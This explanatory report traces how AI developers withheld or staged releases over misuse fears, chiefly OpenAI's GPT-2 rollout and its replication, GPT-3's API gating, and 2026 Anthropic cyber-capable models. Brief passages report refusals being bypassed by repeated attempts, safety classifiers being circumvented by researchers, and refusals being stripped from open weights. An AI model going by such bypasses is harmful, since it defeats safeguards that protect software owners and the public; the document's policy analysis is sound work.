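# When AI developers withheld or staged model releases over fears of misuse

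## Withholding, staged release and what counts as a comparable system

When an AI developer finishes training a model, it has to decide who may use it. It can publish the model for anyone to copy, run it as a paid service, give it to a few chosen partners or keep it in the laboratory. This is usually a commercial decision, but several times since 2019 a developer has held back a working model because it feared what people would do with it. OpenAI did so with the text generator GPT-2 and later with Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice. In April 2026 its competitor Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to a small set of partners working on cyber defence. Withholding means keeping a working model from the public, while staged release means making it available in steps, with time between them to watch for harm.

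Developers may also delay a release for reasons other than misuse. A model may be unreliable, too expensive to serve or more valuable as a secret, or its developer may worry that a striking result will push rivals to move faster. These motives are hard to separate from outside. Solaiman (2023) writes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that developers withhold training code and technical details because of competition, intellectual property and misuse. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription revenue and usage data whether or not it improves security. A single launch can include one delay over misuse and another for a different reason. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners because of its hacking ability, and in the same announcement rationed Claude Fable 5 among its subscribers in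 stages because it could not predict demand.

The distinction matters because the value of a delay over misuse, unlike that of other delays, depends on what is available elsewhere. A company benefits from fixing a faulty product before release whatever its rivals do. But postponing a dangerous product achieves very little if people can get the same thing elsewhere a week later, unless someone uses that week to prepare.

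### What a developer can hand over, and what it can take back

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it without the developer's permission. A model is called open-weight if anyone can download its weights. The usual alternative is access through an application programming interface (API), where the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests. The developer can log or refuse those requests, or cut off a user's access.

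Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from helping with harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the main ones as training the model to decline dangerous requests, using smaller AI systems called classifiers to block such requests as they arrive, and later analyzing usage for patterns of abuse. These safeguards are imprecise in computer security, where attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone repairing a program or from someone planning to break into it. The industry has responded with trusted access, in which developers check who a user is and give vetted users, such as security teams, fuller use of the model than the public gets.

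Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and letting anyone download it. Solaiman set out six levels of access, based on generative systems publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | There is nothing to take back |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | It can halt the next step; past steps depend on what they handed over |
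| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Yes |
| Cloud-based or API | Programmable requests to a model on the developer's servers, sometimes with retraining | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights, with some components such as training data kept back | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | No |

Staged release fits awkwardly in this scheme because it describes a schedule, while the other five categories describe states of access. A developer that publishes the weights of a small version and then a larger one can stop before the next release, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. Developers can also limit hosted, API and downloadable access to approved users. This gating works better for models that stay on a server than for downloads. Solaiman considers it unreliable for downloads because recipients can pass the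 weights on, though it still creates a barrier.

Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of launching them. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both off for every user. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A developer cannot withdraw model weights that others have already copied. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the loss of monitoring, user bans and withdrawal as permanent. Websites that host models can delete copies, which hinders many casual abusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

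Developers cannot fully recall even a hosted model. Shutting down the server does not erase working attack code that users have already obtained, or undo distillation, which means training a competing model on another model's answers. Anthropic considered distillation dangerous enough to build a classifier against it.

### Three tests of comparability

Much of the argument over past delays depends on how soon someone else had a comparable system, meaning one that can do what the withheld model does. The catch-up time is the time from the withheld model's announcement until someone else has such a system. "Comparable" can be judged by three tests. A system passes the skill test if it performs as well as the withheld model, the access test if the public can also use it, and the safeguards test if the public can use it without refusals or blocks that hinder harmful use.

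In a hypothetical case, a developer announces a model on 10 January that finds and exploits software flaws, and offers it only to twenty security firms. On 10 April a rival reports equal results from a model that it keeps in-house. On 10 July a third company opens an equally skilled model to anyone who signs up, with classifiers that block requests for attack code. On 10 December a fourth publishes the weights of an equally skilled model, and users remove its refusals the same day. The catch-up time is three months if a comparable system only has to match the first model's skill, six if it must also be open to the public, and eleven if it must also be usable without safeguards. People who agree on all these facts may therefore still disagree about whether the delay stopped being useful in July or in December, because they define a comparable system differently.

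A model can pass the access test without passing the safeguards test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 routes any request that its classifiers flag as cybersecurity work to a weaker model. In Anthropic's own trials, which included no attempt to evade the classifiers, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks. Its launch therefore gave the public a model with Mythos 5's underlying skill, but not ordinary use of Mythos 5's hacking ability. Open-weight models tend to pass both tests. AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

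The choice of test matters to developers because a rival's release can change their own rules. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". An equally capable rival model with strong safeguards would not meet that condition. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

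Skill is probably the hardest of the three tests to apply, because the answer depends on the task and on the standard of success. In *SoK*, a survey of published evidence on AI and software flaws, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) worked out when AI systems first discovered real vulnerabilities without human help. If most of a system's findings had to be correct, products open to public sign-up arrived 5.0 months after the first system of any kind, and open-weight models 9.9 months after it. If the system had to match an expert's accuracy, the lags were 8.9 and 13.7 months. These dates depend heavily on single sources. Removing the earliest source at either end of the 8.9-month lag changes it to anywhere between 0.2 and 9.7 months.

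Other measurements also vary by task. AISI put the open-weight model GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on short cyber exercises and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites an older estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A system can also be comparable for one purpose and far behind for others. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic reran the cases and reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, but maintained that Mythos 5 surpassed every other model at finding and exploiting flaws in general. Anthropic had an interest in the first finding, but the two claims are compatible.

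Two systems that are equally good at a task are also not necessarily equally useful for harm. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, compared GPT-2 with GROVER, a text generator that wrote believable news more reliably. They noted that GPT-2's broader training might have made it easier to abuse in other ways, and they saw no clear way to rank the two by potential for misuse.

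*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is publicly available and whether people can actually use it. It estimates that running the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own equipment took at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Renting machines is easier, and many people use such models through hosting companies. Still, a model can be available for download well before a small clinic or a lone fraudster has a working system.

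Commey defines an adequate substitute separately for each kind of user and each capability. A model might replace the withheld one for finding flaws but be useless for carrying out an intrusion unaided. A state or a rich criminal group may steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through an intermediary without leaving any public trace. The public catch-up time is therefore an upper limit on how long such an actor must wait, but it is closer to a lower limit for an amateur who lacks hardware and know-how.

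### Four questions, and the evidence for answering them

Every case raises the same four questions: what the developer feared, what it withheld and from whom, when a comparable system was available, and what anyone did with the time in between.

The fear needs to be stated as precisely as the record allows, because it determines which skill a comparable system must match. Worry about cheap propaganda calls for a different comparison from worry about attacks on power stations. It also matters from whom the model was withheld, which is easy to overlook. A limit that excludes the general public but admits fifty companies delays small defenders as well as small criminals, and may not delay a foreign intelligence service at all. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published and when a given kind of user had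 it running. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run them.

According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI staged its 2019 release so that it could study small models before releasing larger ones, and so that researchers and the public had time to adapt. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. In both accounts, the extra time helps only if people do the necessary work. For example, finding flaws early protects the affected machines only once they have been repaired.

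Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Records of decisions give dates and stated reasons, though a company's stated reason need not be its only one. When outsiders rebuild a system, that sets an upper limit on how long the barrier lasted for people with their skills and resources. Experiments can establish whether people mistake generated text or cloned voices for real ones, but not how many criminals will try to use them. Capability tests allow comparisons between models under fixed conditions, which are often easier than real ones; AISI's simulated networks, for instance, had no active defenders. Theory can identify the conditions under which delay helps, but applying it requires measurements that mostly do not exist. Commey lists six missing quantities, including the harm from attackers who could act only if there were an easy public release.

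Counts of misuse are the closest measure of harm, but they miss misuse that stays hidden. In 2019, OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of abusing GPT-2 but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues warned that this did not rule out misuse, since governments and sophisticated criminals are harder to monitor.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had released the model at once, and better monitoring would not change that. If months pass without incident, the delay may have prevented harm, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Researchers often lack even a baseline for comparison. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, and according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically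 against those tools. Developers lack the same information when they decide whether to release a model. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, although the effect of its own decision depended on what they did.

The closest available substitute for observing an immediate release is the period after a comparable system reached the public, when people could do roughly what the developer had feared. It is imperfect because by then defenders have had a warning and some months to act on it, and potential abusers have read the same announcement. Heavy misuse after that date would suggest that the fear was sound and that the delay had at least postponed some harm. Light misuse is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that the danger was small from the start.

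## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the version that wrote best, a decision with no obvious precedent in its own field. OpenAI explained its reasons at the time and discussed them publicly again in May, August and November, which makes GPT-2 one of the best-documented cases of withholding.

### What GPT-2 could do and what OpenAI kept back

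GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, linked from Reddit posts that other users had upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI reported in its February announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that GPT-2 had some ability to answer questions, summarise and translate without any training in those tasks, though it performed far less well than specialised systems.

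GPT-2 was much better at continuing a passage. Given two sentences about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a news story featuring an evolutionary biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. But OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half the attempts were reasonable. The model sometimes repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly or described fires burning under water.

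OpenAI named four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). People could already do all of this by hand, so the worry was that a model would make it cheaper. OpenAI's one suggestive demonstration was that GPT-2, after further training on Amazon reviews, could write new ones with a chosen star rating. But the announcement gave no estimate of how much cheaper a disinformation campaign would become. Solaiman and colleagues later acknowledged that OpenAI had been unsure how to characterise the risk.

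GPT-2 came in four sizes. OpenAI published the smallest, along with code for generating text and a technical paper describing how it had built the models. It withheld the weights of the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. The public could not download the larger models, but a group with enough skill and computing power could follow the paper and train its own on similar web pages. OpenAI acknowledged this in the announcement, and expected only to limit how many organisations would reproduce the model at first and to give AI researchers more time to discuss the consequences.

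In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It gave no date for releasing what it had withheld. Later accounts often describe the decision in stronger terms. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026), for example, says OpenAI declared the model "too dangerous to release", but those words do not appear in the announcement.

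### Why OpenAI chose this model

The idea of withholding a model predated GPT-2. In a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, academics and OpenAI staff asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or abandon publication for security reasons. OpenAI wrote in its charter the same year that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane reconstructed how OpenAI went from discussing such restrictions to adopting them.

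A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff spent much of 2018 trying out the model and asking others whether to worry about "deep fakes for text". Some advised against a release before the American midterm elections that November. The model kept improving with further training. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and sent them to colleagues, who became more alarmed.

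OpenAI had other motives besides fear of misuse. Cameron and another member of the policy team told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. They expected AI to advance quickly and wanted researchers to get used to publishing more cautiously before caution became very important. They were also watching Google, whose researchers had described a related design in January 2019 and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron expected Google to release such work in the usual way and wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first.

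The people recalling the decision have a stake in how others see it, but their accounts are not entirely flattering to OpenAI, and they help explain why the case is so hard to judge. OpenAI wanted to delay misuse and to set an example. The delay would lose most of its value once someone else published a comparable model, while the example could be useful even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

### How a partial release became a staged one

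In February it looked as though OpenAI might publish only the smallest model. The company first called its plan a "staged release" in an update that May, so MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the update as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
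| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples from all four models and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First report on the release and a model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report and a more accurate detector |

OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them, so sources give both sets of figures. Synced (2019), an AI news site, dates the last release to November. That release included code and weights, but OpenAI did not list the full training dataset as part of it. OpenAI had published some of the training data in May.

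In explaining its May release of the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI said it judged the model riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the largest, and thought that many groups could already train something similar. It also considered how easily different users could get coherent text from the model, how much human help this took, and how strongly people wanted the model for legitimate purposes. It said it remained uncertain about some of these factors.

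In a staged release, the developer uses a small model to judge how people might misuse a larger one. If people abuse the small version, the developer can stop before publishing a more dangerous one. But if they don't, the small version may not be good enough to be worth abusing, and people could still abuse a better one. This was a real possibility with GPT-2, because OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable.

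### What OpenAI did with the nine months

OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the larger models before releasing them to the public, and formed partnerships with four institutions. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and the University of Oregon looked for bias in GPT-2's output. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after someone had trained the model further on a specialised subject. The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism examined how extremists might use the model.

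The Middlebury group collected white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. It had no reliable way to score ideology, so it checked whether each copy used distinctive vocabulary and whether the texts fell into separate topics. It concluded that GPT-2 picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly. The experiment showed that someone with the model's weights and a collection of extremist writing could build a propaganda generator, but it did not show that any extremist group was trying to build one.

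According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI negotiated at length with prospective partners over a non-commercial legal agreement for sharing the model, and sometimes provided a secure interface for generating text. In August it published a generic version of the agreement for other laboratories. Solaiman and colleagues also suggested vetting researchers once, then giving them several models on the same terms, an early form of what developers now call trusted access. They warned that every additional partner would increase the chance of a leak or a hack.

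When OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2, it divided possible abusers into people with few skills or resources, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. It found people discussing abuse on public forums, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion to press coverage of GPT-2's announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning had drawn some potential abusers to the technology, though apparently with little result.

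OpenAI left it to governments and specialised companies to track state agencies and similar groups. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It also thought that staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills. Its monitoring was therefore best at observing the people whom the delay was most likely to hinder, and provided little information about those who could most easily get around the delay.

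OpenAI also worked on detecting generated text. In May it published about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, and in November it published a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's output. OpenAI considered the detector too inaccurate to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and information such as how many accounts share an internet address. Publishing the detector also carried a risk, because people who wanted to evade detection could use it to practise.

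Another hope was that the staged release would give ordinary readers time to become more suspicious of what they read. There is little sign that they did. In Cornell's surveys, many respondents noticed mistakes in generated articles but explained them away.

### Why OpenAI released the full model

OpenAI published the largest model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no one writing the code to do it. It had also seen useful applications, including tools that complete program code and correct grammar. Respondents in Cornell's study had found the largest model's articles only slightly more credible than those of the next size down, so releasing it seemed to add little risk.

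OpenAI also reported several findings that weighed against release: people found GPT-2's writing convincing, extremists could adapt the model, and detection was difficult. It released the model anyway, partly because withholding it longer would have offered little protection. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI published the model. Other developers had released larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give developers an example of a complete staged release.

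By November, much of the original reason for the delay was gone, but the demonstration had continued. The release is only weak evidence that OpenAI had come to think GPT-2 was safe, because a developer that still considered its model dangerous might reasonably publish it once people could get something as good elsewhere.

### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Many language researchers suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the academic reaction as largely negative, with many critics considering the model nothing special. OpenAI had given them more reason for suspicion by letting selected news outlets try a demonstration version, as Nolan (2025) recounted in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

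Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected some of the first responses on Twitter. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning professor at the California Institute of Technology, told OpenAI's policy director Jack Clark that the company was spreading fear and treating an active field of research as if it had never existed. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought OpenAI had done good work and then made it seem more important by withholding it. In a blog post that Shevlane quotes, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the decision puzzling because withholding GPT-2 made sense only if OpenAI's technology differed from everyone else's, and the paper looked to him like mainstream research.

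The critics were partly right that GPT-2 was not novel, since its methods were familiar. One researcher joked on Twitter that it was dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points. The test measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next word, and GPT-2 scored 17.48 against a previous best of 18.3 (lower is better). But GPT-2 could stay on a subject for much longer than earlier models. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole passage to predict its last word, it cut perplexity from 99 to 8.6. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and described being shocked by GPT-2's unicorn story.

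Shevlane argues that any developer in OpenAI's position would have faced this suspicion. To justify withholding a model, the developer must identify something it does that existing models do not. Researchers get credit for the same kind of novelty, so a warning about danger also sounds like a boast. The need for novelty also narrowed the discussion of risk. OpenAI concentrated on text generation, where GPT-2 was clearly ahead, although language models could also help governments monitor what people write. Other available models were already about as good at that, so withholding GPT-2 would have done little to reduce that risk.

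Clark replied to the sceptics that the field needed practice. He told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that if researchers built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, they would need many past examples of how to handle risky research. Since there were none, OpenAI had to create some. This is a reason to experiment with publication, but it does not explain why the experiment needed so much publicity. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had staged the release of its own text generator, praised the effort to design a gradual process but questioned the "fanfare".

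The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also criticised how OpenAI had presented the danger. In February 2019, it took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but said the company had hinted at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI's later partnerships and reports partly answered this criticism, but they came after the alarming headlines.

Withholding the model also hindered research. Anandkumar complained that other scientists could not reproduce OpenAI's results, and the AI magazine The Gradient published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. The magazine also published *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the decision. Vanya Cohen, who helped build a public version of GPT-2, argued that the delay slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because language models were the best tools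 for recognising their own output.

Clark and his colleague Miles Brundage answered this argument in the report they wrote with Solaiman and others. They agreed that releasing models could help defenders, but pointed out that it also makes misuse possible and that defences fail. OpenAI's own detector weakened Cohen's case somewhat. It used a different kind of language model, RoBERTa, and did better than detectors built on versions of GPT-2 of similar size. Researchers could therefore do useful detection work with samples of GPT-2's writing and without its weights. They could not use those samples to find out how further training would change the writing, which Middlebury and Texas needed special access to study.

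The most damaging objection was that others could easily rebuild GPT-2. Shevlane cites an assistant professor at New York University who thought that one person with enough computing power could do it in a month or two. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was less useful because GPT-2 was easy to replicate, although the release might set a precedent for later projects.

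OpenAI replied that being able to build a model is different from publishing it. It had never expected to prevent replication. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, yet no one had publicly released a full-size language model. Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan published theirs that same month. OpenAI's claim that restraint was possible was therefore true for about half a year, but it depended on every capable group withholding its model.

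### The attempt to set publication norms

OpenAI wanted other laboratories to develop shared rules for publishing risky work. In March 2019 it held a discussion on the subject with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and research organisations, and in June the two began a joint project. That month, Clark also presented staged release to the US Congress as a prototype for responsible norms. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the software company Salesforce drew on the Partnership's ideas when it decided to publish its language model CTRL. Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's director of research, considered the staged release a useful experiment because it had made researchers debate details they would need to get right.

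Solaiman and colleagues recommended better methods for weighing the benefits and harms of publication, shared arrangements for outside researchers to study unreleased models, and more communication between laboratories. They made the last recommendation because OpenAI had often been unable to find out how close other groups were to rebuilding GPT-2. Researchers rarely discuss unpublished work, and OpenAI did not always know whom to ask.

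Shevlane is pessimistic about such norms. More than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations appeared at one leading machine-learning conference in 2020. Universities have little power to stop their researchers from publishing, and researchers build their careers on papers about popular subjects. Most advances are also small, so the techniques needed to reproduce a withheld model are usually public already. A norm of delay can therefore fail if a single group disagrees with it.

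According to The Decoder, the industry abandoned withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and then released them. That only partly describes GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. OpenAI withheld the weights and offered access through an API, which gave it control over users that it had lacked with GPT-2.

Clark left OpenAI in December 2020 and helped found Anthropic. He later became more wary of acting on predictions of harm. In a 2024 essay quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, he looked back on GPT-2 and warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, particularly those that give governments powers they will not want to give back. He still stood by one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

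### The dispute over GPT-2 in 2025

OpenAI reinterpreted the decision in March 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It reasoned that a developer who expects this can practise for it only by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and gave GPT-2 as its example. OpenAI now expected AI to improve more gradually and favoured iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, observing how people use it and applying the lessons to the next one.

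Brundage, who had left OpenAI, accused it of rewriting history. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025) quotes his reply that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. OpenAI had published the model in steps, sharing what it learned at each, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage maintained that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but denied that OpenAI could have known this in February 2019.

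OpenAI may have softened its criticism of its earlier caution over GPT-2. Its text now calls that caution "outsized", but the version Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* calls it "disproportionate", the word Brundage objected to.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the main point. The February announcement listed ordinary abuses of GPT-2 itself, such as spam and fake news, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. The May update set out a process of learning from each release. OpenAI's later account has some basis, since Clark spoke at the time of creating examples for the development of AGI, and Cameron told Shevlane that the policy team was preparing for more powerful systems. But Cameron expected rapid progress over several years, which is compatible with gradual improvement. Brundage's version also simplifies the record, because in February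 OpenAI had not committed to releasing the larger models at all.

Brundage was more worried that OpenAI might be taking the case as a reason to shift the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Mowshowitz likewise thought that the concerns about GPT-2 looked silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of iterative deployment was to test such fears while the developer could still switch the model off. OpenAI could not really switch GPT-2 off, because it had released each version for download.

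Nolan reported that OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment on Brundage's criticism. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan he thought iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. In 2019 OpenAI could choose how much each release differed from the last, because it had already trained all four versions of GPT-2 and could test them before publishing the first. A developer that learns from one generation of models before training the next has less control over how much they differ, and Trager doubted OpenAI's assurance that the difference would be small.

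## How long others took to rebuild GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI and its critics both expected others to rebuild GPT-2. The time others took to rebuild it, and then its much larger successor GPT-3, is the best available evidence of how long a developer can keep such a model to itself after describing it publicly.

### The copies and rivals of 2019

The first serious rival was Grover, which Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started in April 2019 and announced in late May. Grover's largest version was about the size of the full GPT-2, but the team trained it on news articles and let users specify a headline and a web address, which made its output easier to control. In the team's tests, people rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans.

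Zellers told Shevlane that his group had first tried to get GPT-2 from OpenAI, which at the time offered only restricted use of a smaller version. The group then built its own model to study how to detect generated news. It published the training code, small text generators and detectors of every size. It sent the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email, and Zellers vetted them by searching for their names on Google. This was a much weaker barrier than OpenAI's legal agreements. The group posted the largest generator in September, when several other large models were already public.

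On 6 June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2. He planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the project took about 200 hours and cost him €600 to €800. Google also gave him free use of its specialised processors, worth about $43,000 by his estimate, through a programme for researchers.

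Jack Clark and two of GPT-2's creators talked to Leahy about how propagandists might use the model, but he still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, then changed Leahy's mind. Shlegeris thought releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, but he wanted laboratories to get used to respecting each other's caution before they built more dangerous systems. Leahy did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm.

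Leahy's model also performed poorly. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 109, far worse than GPT-2's 8.6. In an *Addendum* (2019) to his announcement, Leahy wrote that it was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his training method differed in important ways. He thought the faults were easy to fix, and that someone might save money by building a better model from his.

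A good full-size copy of GPT-2 became publicly available on 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had released one. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, adapted Grover's code and collected their own training data from web pages linked on Reddit. Their model, OpenGPT-2, was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 at predicting text on most tests, but better than the next size down.

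In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000, which covers only one successful attempt. Gokaslan told Shevlane that the project had used about $500,000 of free computing from Google to train ten versions, of which the first turned out to be the best. He also thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a copy for under $10,000.

Two companies announced larger models at about the same time. In August the chipmaker Nvidia described Megatron, which had 8.3 billion parameters, and published the training code but not the weights. In September the software company Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Researchers had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful for abuse. CTRL partly removed that obstacle by letting users choose a style of writing, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy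 forum. Staff at the Partnership on AI had given Salesforce questions to consider, but did not recommend publishing the model.

| Model | Announced in 2019 | Parameters | Compared with the full GPT-2 | When the public could download it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | Late May | About 1.5 billion | Better at fake news, but more specialised | September |
| Leahy's copy | 6 June | 1.5 billion | Much worse | He withheld it |
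| OpenGPT-2 | 22 August | 1.5 billion | Slightly worse | 22 August |
| Megatron | August | 8.3 billion | Much larger | Nvidia withheld the weights |
| CTRL | September | 1.6 billion | Slightly larger and easier to steer | September |

If a comparable system only has to match GPT-2's skill, the catch-up time was about three and a half months, at least for writing news. It may have been shorter, since OpenAI did not say when the other groups it knew of had replicated GPT-2. If the system must also be open to the public, the catch-up time was 189 days, from 14 February to 22 August. It was also 189 days if the system must be available without safeguards, because OpenGPT-2 was released with none. If OpenGPT-2 is considered slightly too weak to count, the catch-up time was about seven months, ending with CTRL in September. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 after 264 days, so OpenGPT-2 shortened the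 delay by 75 days.

### Why some groups published and others did not

The delay would have been shorter if more groups had chosen to release their own models. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own version of GPT-2 and announced in May that it would not release a larger model before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated, but released only a small version of its text generator out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the matter. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard withheld a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had described in June.

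Shevlane attributes some of this restraint to companies reviewing papers before publication and employing lawyers and press officers who worry about a dangerous release. Universities do less of this, which may be why students were the first to publish a full-size copy.

Google's free computing also made the delay less effective. Grover, Leahy's copy, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL all ran on Google's chips. Gokaslan attributed Google's support to its commercial interests. Programmers must adapt the training code for a large model to a particular kind of chip, so if the best-known models ran on Google's chips, later researchers would be more likely to rent those chips. Nvidia had a similar reason to publish Megatron's code, which made large models easier to train on its chips. The head of Google's programme supported the Brown students but asked them to release their model quietly.

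### GPT-3 and its API

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and started offering the model through an API in June. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and took more than 100 times as much computation to train. It was OpenAI's first commercial product, so the company had a financial reason to withhold the weights in addition to its fear of misuse.

People had to apply to use GPT-3, and OpenAI could vet companies that wanted to build it into their products. Its rules prohibited targeted political messaging, among other things, and it could enforce them by scanning what users typed and what the model wrote. Outside researchers could also study the model without receiving a copy, which gave them less reason to build their own. Zellers's group and the Brown students had both undermined the GPT-2 release by building models, partly because they could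 not get OpenAI's. OpenAI dropped the GPT-3 waiting list in November 2021, about eighteen months after the paper, but still controlled how people could use the model.

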